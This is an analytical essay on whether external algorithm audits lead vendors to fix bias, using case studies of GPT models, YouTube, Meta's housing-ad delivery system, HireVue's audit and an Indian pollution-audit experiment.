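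OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 on human ratings, partly to make its output less toxic, and called the result InstructGPT. The audit may have had little influence on this, since OpenAI's own developers had already mentioned the association between Muslims and violence. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) reports two replications with InstructGPT that found few violent continuations and only a weak bias against Muslims, though part of the drop came from a stricter definition of violence.

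They then replaced the word "Muslims" with invented full names common among Muslims, and did the same for other religions. Violent continuations became several times more common, and the bias against Muslims was clear again. OpenAI's training had mostly changed how the model responded when a user named the religion outright.

Even that improvement partly disappeared in the next product. ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's when the prompt named the religion, and about as strong as InstructGPT's when the prompt used only personal names. Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that continued development had undone much of the earlier repair. A good re-audit therefore doesn't guarantee that a repair will last, because a vendor can undo it while working on something else.

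But a reworded prompt can change a model's answers even if nobody has tried to repair the model. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the language models tested scored lower on six standard benchmarks when researchers paraphrased the questions. For *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), researchers reran published tests of gender bias with modified prompts. On one test, the bias score of the same model, Flan-T5-large, went from 0.42 to −0.10, which reversed the direction of the measured bias.

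These results make it harder to accuse a vendor of a narrow fix. If a repaired model fails a reworded test, the auditor needs to know how the old model performed on the same wording. Hemmatian and colleagues tested personal names only on the newer models, so they could not tell whether OpenAI's training had also reduced that bias somewhat.

### YouTube's conspiracy videos

A re-audit of YouTube found little improvement even on the topics the first audit had covered. In mid-2019, Hussein and colleagues measured how much misinformation YouTube showed to accounts that had watched conspiracy videos. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues repeated much of that audit in March 2021 for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021). They expected better results because YouTube had pledged to reduce misinformation.

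Their bots logged in as 30-year-old Americans, watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and ran searches after every second video. The researchers did ten runs for each of the five topics. They labeled each video YouTube offered as debunking the theory (−1), neutral (0) or promoting it (+1), so lower scores are better. For recommendations, they averaged the labels. For searches, they gave higher-ranked videos more weight, so the first of ten results counted ten times as much as the last.

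| Topic | Search, 2019 | Search, 2021 | Recommendations, 2019 | Recommendations, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Chemtrails | −0.20 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Flat earth | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Moon landing | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Vaccines | −0.80 | −0.63 | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant. Recommendations about the moon landing improved, while search results and recommendations about vaccines both got worse. Among the vaccine recommendations, the share of debunking videos fell from 29% to 9%, and the share promoting the conspiracy theory rose from 1% to 8%. Averaged over all topics, both scores were slightly worse than in 2019, though not significantly.

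Not all of this can fairly be blamed on YouTube's algorithm, because the available videos had also changed. The pandemic had produced a lot of new material about vaccines. Searches for "chemtrails", the theory that aircraft spray dangerous chemicals, now brought up a Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title. Harmless results like this can improve a search engine's misinformation score even if its engineers change nothing. Tomlein and colleagues had also used twice as many starting videos as the first audit. The re-audit is decent evidence that YouTube's pledges had not solved the problem by 2021, but it provides little evidence about whether engineers fit their repairs to audits.

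### What the repairs cost

If a product fails on darker faces, the obvious repair is to collect more photographs of them. IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs to make face data more diverse. The licenses allowed others to reuse the pictures, but *Saving Face* points out that neither the people who uploaded them nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a face-recognition dataset. IBM described the collection in January 2019, after the re-audit of its product, so the collection cannot explain the improvement the auditors measured.

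Demand for such data can lead to worse practices. *Saving Face* also describes a startup that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for the faces of millions of citizens, taken without their consent from street cameras, airports and a national database. Nothing suggests that an audit prompted the deal, but it shows how a company can make its data more diverse in a way that harms the people it had left out. Auditors face a milder form of the same problem. To balance their celebrity photographs, Raji and colleagues had to draw on a smaller pool of Black celebrities, whose pictures were therefore twice as likely as those of white celebrities to end up in the test.

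Vendors can also react by making their products harder to test. In September 2019, IBM removed facial recognition from its public API. Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after appearing in the re-audit. Both decisions kept some developers away from flawed products, but business customers could keep using them, and auditors lost affordable access.

### Narrow repairs still help, and hidden tests can widen them

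Optimists reply that even a narrow repair helps users. Far more people presumably search for "CEO" than for "CEO United States", and InstructGPT's users saw fewer violent stories about Muslims. But the value of a narrow repair depends on the task. Raji and colleagues doubt that more accurate gender classification was the best thing to ask of vendors, because software that allows only two genders excludes some people even when it works as intended.

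Auditors can also make it harder for vendors to repair only what was tested by keeping some questions secret. Suppose they write 200 questions and publish 100 of them. At first the product gets 40% of each set wrong. A year later it gets 5% of the published questions wrong and 30% of the hidden ones. Errors fell by 35 points on the published questions but only 10 on the hidden ones, so most of the improvement was limited to the published questions. A vendor that expects to be retested on hidden questions has a reason to look for the underlying cause of its errors, because it does not know which cases to patch.

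Auditors have difficulty keeping their questions secret when the product runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor can record everything they send. NIST avoids this problem by having companies submit their algorithms and running them on photographs that it never releases. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it especially unlikely that vendors have fitted their systems to this test. Auditors of a chatbot or a search engine can't usually obtain the system, so they would have to write new questions each time, which would make the results less comparable with the previous round's.

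Some evidence suggests that hidden tests lead to broader improvement. In 2022 the French company Idemia advertised nearly identical false-match rates across demographic groups on NIST's test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Age estimation, which *Saving Face* found to be a weak spot, now has its own NIST test. Differences between groups were shrinking among the newest entries in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

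The record for face matching is more mixed. When the Federation compared successive versions of leading systems, it found that some developers had greatly reduced the differences between groups, while others had made no progress or had let them grow. Vendors gain less from a narrow repair when the test is hidden, but they can still ignore a bad score, or decline to enter because NIST's tests are voluntary.

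## The case that laws, courts and buyers do the work

NIST, newspapers and universities can publish a vendor's bad score, but they cannot make the vendor fix anything. Some researchers and campaigners conclude that an audit only supplies evidence, and that vendors change when someone with power over them, such as a court, a regulator or a large customer, acts on it.

Raji and colleagues reached a version of this view by comparing 13 audit systems from other fields, including company accounts, nursing homes, organic food and medical devices. All 13 give auditors some access to confidential information, such as clinical records. Nearly all have specific standards to test against, and many set out what happens after the audit, for example by letting the auditor recommend fixes. Outside auditors of AI usually have none of this, and Raji and colleagues doubt that audits alone will make AI companies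 accountable. One of the systems also uses publication as a threat. In the United States, an oversight board inspects the firms that audit public companies, and it publishes the defects it finds in a firm only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months.

They also want auditors to ask narrower questions. If an auditor asks whether an advertising platform is biased, the platform can argue about what "biased" means, but a court can use an audit that asks whether the platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 US law against housing discrimination.

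In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research group that favors stricter regulation of technology companies, went further, objecting that audits require a company to inspect, document and report but do not forbid anything. It argued that large companies can absorb audits as a cost of doing business, and that audits draw attention away from rules that would limit what companies may do. It also objected that the work of finding harm falls on researchers and communities with far less money than the companies. The institute saw more value in narrow inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms, where the regulator had a clear legal standard and could weigh the results alongside other evidence, including testimony from executives. The institute accepted, however, that independent audits such as Gender Shades had been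 pivotal in rallying campaigners.

Housing advertising on Facebook is a good test of these arguments because reporters, academics, private plaintiffs and the federal government all tried to change it, and outsiders measured it again after several of the attempts.

### Press audits and promises

In October 2016, ProPublica reporters bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, targeting people who were looking for a home and excluding anyone to whom Facebook had assigned an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook based these affinities on the pages and posts a person had liked. It approved the ad 15 minutes later, according to *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. The company replied that its policies prohibited discrimination. It also planned to move the affinity categories to another section of its advertising tool.

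Two weeks later Facebook promised to stop letting advertisers filter housing, job or credit ads by ethnicity, as *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016) reported. In February 2017 it said it would step up enforcement. According to the Benton Institute's *Facebook (Still) Letting Housing Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, ProPublica tested the promise that November by buying dozens of rental ads and asking Facebook to hide them from groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad within minutes, as FlowingData's *Facebook still allowed race exclusion for housing advertisers* (2017) noted.

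A year of bad publicity had therefore produced little more than a promise. But the 2016 article also led to a federal investigation and lawsuits, which moved more slowly. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began investigating Facebook late that year, according to The Habitat Group. A first lawsuit followed in November 2016, and the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, sued with several regional housing groups in March 2018.

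There was a precedent for using the courts. ProPublica noted that the New York Times had lost a Fair Housing Act case in 1989 and then agreed to review housing ads before printing them. By 2016 the newspaper's software was rejecting phrases such as "whites only" and flagging possible code words such as "near churches" for a person to check.

### What the 2019 settlement left in place

Facebook settled with the civil rights groups in March 2019. It agreed to build a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads, with few targeting options, and a page where anyone could search all the housing ads (NFHA, *Facebook Settlement*, 2019). The settlement set deadlines for both and gave the plaintiffs the right to test the platform. Two rounds of press coverage had not produced comparable results.

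Most of these changes limited what advertisers could choose. But after an advertiser has picked an audience, Facebook decides which members of it see the ad. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested this stage in *Discrimination through optimization* by running ads with identical target audiences. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

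The researchers also ran ads with images so transparent that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered them differently depending on the hidden image. Viewers' reactions could not explain this, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested. This was some evidence that Facebook's delivery system contributed to discrimination. HUD had recently brought its own case against Facebook, and the company had responded that HUD had "no evidence" of this.

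Another audit tested one of the settlement's remedies. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser, such as its customers, and found other users who resembled them. For housing, job and credit ads, the settlement barred the tool from using age, gender, ZIP code and several other profile fields. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) fed both tools lists of 10,000 New York voters whose gender they knew, then ran the same ad to the resulting audiences. When the list was all women, the ad went to an audience that was 96.1% female with the old tool and 91.2% female with the new one.

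The new tool did not need to know anyone's gender, because it could combine other information that differs between men and women. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. Facebook had removed the inputs that the settlement listed, but the output had barely changed. If a legal agreement specifies the wrong thing, it can lead to a narrow fix, just as a published test can.

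### How the Variance Reduction System works

HUD referred its case to the Justice Department, which sued the company, by then renamed Meta, on 21 June 2022. A court approved a settlement six days later. The complaint covered the delivery stage, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics to determine who saw housing ads. Claims Journal (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing, but the company agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to change how it delivers housing ads.

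Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. Facebook's revenue in the last quarter of 2018 was almost $17 billion, so it was taking in about that much every minute. If the settlement changed Meta's behavior, it was because the court could enforce a numerical target, not because of the penalty.

Meta's new delivery system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), tries to make the people who see a housing ad resemble the people who could have seen it. It counts impressions, where one impression is one showing of an ad to one user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the definitions. For a group g, such as women:

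eligible ratio(g) = impressions of any ads on Meta in the past 30 days among eligible users in g ÷ the same count for all eligible users

delivery ratio(g) = impressions of this ad shown to g ÷ all impressions of this ad

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose women have an eligible ratio of 55% and men 45%, and Meta shows the ad 700 times to women and 300 times to men. The variance is ½ × (|0.55 − 0.70| + |0.45 − 0.30|) = 0.15, or 15%. This is the share of impressions, 150 of the 1,000, that would have to move from women to men for the two ratios to match. To bring the variance down to 10%, Meta would have to move 50.

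Meta calculates the variance for race the same way, with four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and Other. Users state their own gender, but Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

The system corrects an imbalance through the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Each ad gets a score:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality score

The VRS multiplies the bid. With a bid of 2, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02, an ad scores 0.12 and loses to a rival that scores 0.15. If the VRS raises the bid by half, the ad scores 0.17 and wins. The software that decides whether to raise or lower the bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's variance. It does not receive the user's race or gender.

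In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets, which Meta had to meet in stages by the end of that year. They set the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within a limit. The table compares the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions with the results in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Limit on an ad's variance | Share of ads that must meet it | Share that met it, May to August 2024 |
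|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, is the independent reviewer under the settlement. Meta proposed and pays the firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse recalculates the variance for each housing ad from impression counts that Meta supplies. Its results matched Meta's to the decimal on every target, so Meta had calculated the variance correctly from those counts. Guidehouse also built artificial data to check how Meta samples users and estimates race. But as Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse has no privileged access to Meta's internal data and runs no test ads, so it can do little to check whether the counts are true.

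### An independent test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran two copies of each ad, one with the VRS and one without. Since Meta could reject a housing ad that lacked the housing label, they used ads for other products and services, including a hair product, golf, universities and insurance, and turned the VRS on by labeling one copy as housing. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender.

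The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all of them with it. There was less variance by gender to reduce, because 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5%.

Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the VRS. This weakens the measurement, because those ads were bound to look close to their own average. Even so, golf ads and hair-product ads, which would normally reach very different people, reached a similar racial mix with the system on. The system was clearly making the ads' audiences more alike, though it is less certain that it was moving them toward the right mix.

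The repair raised advertisers' costs. On average, an ad with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people for the same budget, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. The two copies of each ad went to different samples of voters to keep the copies from competing with each other, so other advertisers' bids may explain some of the difference in individual pairs. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, whose ads would otherwise have gone mainly to Black women, the copy with the system on reached fewer people in both of the groups compared.

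Making an ad's audience fairer does not have to shrink it. The researchers also tried splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For all the groups compared, this usually reached more people than the VRS did with the same money. Most advertisers could not do this themselves, because they often don't know the race or gender of their audience and Meta does not let them target housing ads by gender. Meta could do it for them, using the estimates it already makes.

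### Meeting the target without reaching more people

The settlement does not require Meta to show housing ads to more people. Imana and colleagues identify several ways Meta could meet its targets without doing so.

The formula counts impressions, so showing an ad repeatedly to one person counts as much as showing it to many people. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.

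Meta could also reduce the variance by showing fewer ads to the group that sees more of them. Suppose an ad would have reached 700 women and 300 men, once each, and the system cuts this to 300 women and 300 men. With the same eligible ratios, the variance falls from 20% to zero, even though 400 fewer women see the ad and no more men do.

The targets also count ads rather than impressions, so a small ad matters as much as a large one. Up to 19% of ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, and nothing in the settlement prevents these from being the largest. The researchers looked at about 33,000 political ads from 2024, which they assumed were similar in size to housing and job ads. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. They want the reviewer to check whether Meta is exempting its largest advertisers, though they do not accuse it of doing so.

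Another problem with the eligible ratio is that it gives more weight to people who use Meta's products heavily. If an eligible audience consists of 100 women who each saw 10 ads in the past month and 100 men who each saw 30, the women are half of the audience but received only a quarter of the impressions. An ad that Meta shows to men three times out of four would then have a variance of zero.

These gaps weaken the claim that courts succeed where auditors fail. The Justice Department obtained an enforceable target, and Meta met it. But lawyers and engineers had chosen a measure they could calculate from Meta's records, and that measure can improve without anyone seeing more housing ads. It took another external audit to measure the drawbacks of the fix.

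### Ads that the court order did not cover

The settlement required the VRS only for housing ads. In October 2023 Meta voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads in the United States, as its vice president of civil rights announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Imana and colleagues could then compare ads that a court order covered with ads that it did not, at the same company and under nominally the same system.

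The researchers ran the hair-product ad under each label. Without the VRS, 60–65% of the ad's impressions went to Black users. With the housing label, the share was 43–44%, close to the researchers' estimate of the eligible ratio. With the job or credit label, it was 55–60%, not much lower than without the VRS. They tested only one ad on three audiences, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain. But it is hard to see why the same technology would work so much less well for jobs and credit unless Meta had set a looser target where no court was checking.

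Other companies provide a rougher comparison. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes the VRS as an exception among advertising platforms. Other platforms also stop US advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by demographic group, but this does not correct the skew from their own delivery choices.

The lawsuits and settlements therefore seem to have changed Meta much more than publicity did. The audits still mattered. HUD opened its investigation after a newsroom bought an ad, and academics showed that the delivery stage could skew an audience while Facebook was denying there was any evidence of it. Without the audits, the Justice Department might have settled for another list of banned inputs. But the new system came more than six years after the first article.

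After Gender Shades, by contrast, Microsoft released a fix within months and without a lawsuit. Commercial incentives may explain the difference. A more accurate face classifier is a better product, and Microsoft could advertise the improvement. The VRS means advertisers reach fewer people for their money, so Meta had a financial reason not to build it.

Legal pressure can also expire. The Justice Department had said that court oversight of Meta would run through 27 June 2026. In September 2026, according to NFHA (2026), the Trump administration was moving to eliminate a 50-year-old legal standard used to enforce civil rights protections, while 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing those protections. If federal enforcement depends on who is in office, a vendor may save money by waiting for a change of administration instead of fixing its system.

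### Whether a legal duty to be audited is enough

A settlement binds one company after years of investigation. Legislators can instead require audits of a whole industry before any investigation, as New York City does for hiring tools and the European Union does for very large platforms. The two laws differ in what happens after the audit.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of each yearly audit of a hiring tool, but it does not set a level of bias at which they must stop using the tool. Although a rejected applicant could use the published figures in a discrimination case, the law itself lets the employer decide what to do about a bad result. Those who think evidence matters only when someone acts on it would therefore consider the law incomplete.

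The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a platform to respond to its auditor's recommendations within a month, either describing what it has done or justifying its refusal. This rules out silence, the weakest response on the scale, though the platform can still dispute the findings.

The European law, however, is vaguer than the Meta settlement. According to the AI Now Institute, it requires audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", which gives auditors a lot of room to choose the least threatening questions. The accounting firm Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods where there were no specific parameters. The Justice Department could set a percentage limit for variance, but nobody can do that for systemic risk. But a broad duty lets an auditor raise problems that legislators did not foresee, whereas Guidehouse's task is to check Meta's figures against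 fixed targets.

Evidence from other fields is also mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which found that patients considered the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. This shows that inspections affect behavior, but the effect may fade when the inspectors leave. A study of ten US jurisdictions found inflated and inconsistent restaurant grades, and one grading scheme drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. Legally required inspections seem to help most when inspectors return often and check the right things, which a law alone does not guarantee.

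### When buyers have a reason to care

A large customer can act faster than a court by refusing to buy or by making an audit a condition of the contract. Raji and colleagues note that legislators have proposed bias tests for facial recognition bought by public agencies. This pressure works best when the fault harms the buyer. A hospital does not want a diagnostic tool that gives wrong diagnoses, so poor audit results give it a reason to choose another.

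Most of Meta's advertisers, by contrast, could not have noticed a racial skew, because Facebook did not tell them the race of the people who saw their ads. Those who got a skewed audience were often getting what they paid for, since Facebook was looking for the users most likely to click. Fixing the skew then raised the cost of reaching each person. If Meta had listened only to its customers, it would probably have left the delivery system unchanged.

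The law can give buyers a reason to care by making them liable too. The 2019 settlement with Facebook left open discrimination charges against more than 70 employers and a class action against large employers, including T-Mobile and Amazon, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices*. In the charges, a union and individual workers accused employers of using Facebook's tools to keep job ads from older workers, women or both. The class action was over ads hidden from older workers.

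An employer facing such a claim has good reason to ask a platform who will see its ads. But in these cases, the employers had allegedly narrowed the audiences themselves. If an employer advertised to everyone and Facebook then showed the ad mostly to young men, the employer might never find out that it had grounds to complain.

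## The case that audits can serve the vendor

Similarly, employers who buy software that scores job applicants see the scores but have little way of knowing whether the software is fair. The vendor can reassure them by commissioning an audit, which is often the only evidence they have. Critics call it audit-washing when a vendor uses a weak or narrow audit to look accountable without changing anything. They think such an audit does more harm than none, because customers who might have asked hard questions stop asking. They also point to vendors that respond to unwelcome audits by shutting the auditors out, which leaves the public knowing less than before.

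### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software for recorded video interviews, and The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) lists Walmart and Goldman Sachs among its users. Its algorithms score candidates' answers, and some models also used candidates' facial movements. The privacy group EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. About a year later, on 12 January 2021, HireVue released an audit by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue's press release quoted the audit's main finding, that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

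The quotation is accurate, but the audit covered less than a customer might assume. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) deals only with HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the custom ones it builds for individual employers. The ready-made assessments produce eight scores, for qualities such as adaptability and willingness to learn. In the case ORCAA examined, the lowest-ranked candidates were rejected, the highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA checked whether the algorithm's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. It did not check whether high scorers turn out to be good at their jobs, so the software would pass even if it copied reviewers who reward something irrelevant to the job.

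ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then ranked their concerns, reviewed HireVue's documents and recorded what the company planned to do. ORCAA's published account describes no test of the software by ORCAA itself.

The main legal check for bias in US hiring is a ratio:

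adverse impact ratio = pass rate of the lowest-scoring group ÷ pass rate of the highest-scoring group

If 70% of women and 75% of men pass an assessment, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.93, above the usual threshold of 0.8. HireVue was already calculating this ratio before the audit, and ORCAA wrote that every assessment met the standard. But ORCAA published no pass rates from a real assessment, so an outsider cannot tell whether a typical ratio was 0.81 or 0.99.

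ORCAA listed 20 remedial steps. HireVue had taken or begun six of them before the audit and had completed four since. Five more were in progress, and five were only planned. ORCAA said it relied on HireVue's word for all of this.

At least one of the completed steps fixed a real problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which eliminated the difference. It is less clear that the candidates benefited, since an algorithm replaced the human reviewer and ORCAA did not report how their scores changed.

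The press release is easier to criticize than the audit. HireVue (2021) said ORCAA had examined "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative", because it had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult one. Testing a hard case is a sensible way to find faults, and a good result is somewhat reassuring about easier cases. But it is no evidence about the custom assessments, which ORCAA left out, and someone who read only the press release would not know about that exclusion. Readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

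HireVue had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020 and was removing it from old ones as they came up for annual review. It announced the change on the same day as the audit's release, which made it easy to credit the audit. The company said its research had found that visual data added little once its language analysis improved. EPIC (2021) pointed to its own complaint and noted that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. Either explanation fits the dates better than crediting the audit does. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, in an essay that Low (2021) reposted, accused HireVue of mischaracterizing the audit.

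HireVue can fairly point out, as ORCAA did, that no law required it to commission an audit and that most of its competitors had not. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) that the company discarded datasets that led to different outcomes by race, gender or age, and that only about 20% of customers used the automated scoring. HireVue also kept commissioning audits. In April 2021 it published one by a workforce-science firm, which found no weaknesses that "critically undermine HireVue's approach". In January 2023 it hired another firm to test its algorithms for bias by race and gender under New York City's rules (HireVue, 2023).

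HireVue is therefore a mild case of audit-washing at most. The audit led to some changes, and ORCAA was candid about the audit's limits. But the press release included the favorable sentence and left out those limits, which stayed in a document few people would read.

### Would standards for auditors help?

There were no rules about what an AI audit must cover or how a vendor may describe it, so nobody had broken any. Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that without standards, reports like HireVue's are "a consulting gig". ForHumanity trains AI auditors and offers a certification course, so it stands to gain if the field adopts formal standards. But Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University (NYU), described the same gap in NYU Tandon's *Workplace AI vendors, employers rush to set bias auditing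 bar*. She said companies were racing to set the standard by conducting audits before any government agency could define one.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that audits in these conditions can be harmful. A vendor that audits itself can easily slip into "safety-washing", the equivalent for claims about safety. Outside auditors are better, but only if they work to credible standards. An industry that writes its own standards undermines more serious efforts, and inconsistent standards add to the problem because no single method becomes accepted.

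In their view, a fixed official standard would not solve this, because AI products change too quickly. Within a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model, began accepting images and gained an image generator. Early auditors of text-only models did not test whether the models could carry out long plans, because nobody thought they could. Then in early 2023, a program called AutoGPT made language models carry out such plans. A vendor could have passed every test on the old list and still sold a product with untested risks. Companies may also know the test in advance. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers without the public knowing.

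Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, modeled on the independent bodies that maintain rules in accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicine. The board would keep updating the rules for audits, have auditors examine how a company builds and tests its systems as well as the finished product, and try to change companies' attitudes to safety. Their diagnosis is persuasive, but their case for the board rests mostly on analogies with industries whose products change more slowly, and they acknowledge that companies have captured standard-setters in some of those industries.

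A board could have required HireVue to publish its pass rates and say which products the audit left out, but the board would not necessarily have changed who hired ORCAA.

### Paying the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on that problem comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper, with the state recertifying auditors every two years and barring firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

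Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants kept the old system. For the chosen plants, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
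3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the re-checks earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some of the plants under the old system and found that the audits had been dishonest. For particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59%. The auditors had reported readings just under the limit for most plants, which looked legal without looking suspiciously good.

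| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limits under the old system was 29 percentage points higher than the share the re-checks found. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that were not paying them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

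The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the variation between plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The way the regulator penalized plants explains this. Closure notices and orders to cut off utilities made up fewer than 10% of its actions when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% when a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would bring the harshest penalties, which supports the view that audits work when someone with power acts on them.

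The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

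AI audits have the same conflict of interest. HireVue hired its auditor, ORCAA, and Meta pays the firm that reviews its housing ads. Nothing suggests that either auditor falsified anything, but a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to accept a narrow scope and phrase its findings gently.

Gujarat's remedy is harder to transfer to AI audits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit, but ORCAA's conclusions came largely from interviews and documents, and it noted that fairness has few hard and fast rules. Re-checks could work for adverse impact ratios or error rates if the vendor kept the tested version available. Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year. An AI auditor may need months to understand one company's systems, and Duflo and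 colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Gujarat's regulator could also have a plant's electricity cut off, a threat that few AI vendors face.

### When vendors shut auditors out

Vendors can also act against auditors they do not pay, as Facebook did with the NYU researchers and Instagram did with AlgorithmWatch. The NYU team, the Ad Observatory, studied political advertising on Facebook through Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed to share the ads they saw. Facebook warned the researchers in the summer of 2020 that the extension would break its terms, and in October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts and their access to the platform.

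Facebook said it acted to protect privacy. Clark (2021) wrote for the company in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and information about people who had never installed it. Clark linked the decision to Facebook's privacy program under an FTC order. Facebook had reason to be cautious because it had paid a $5 billion penalty after an outside developer harvested user data in the name of research. It had also offered the NYU team a dataset on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which the team declined.

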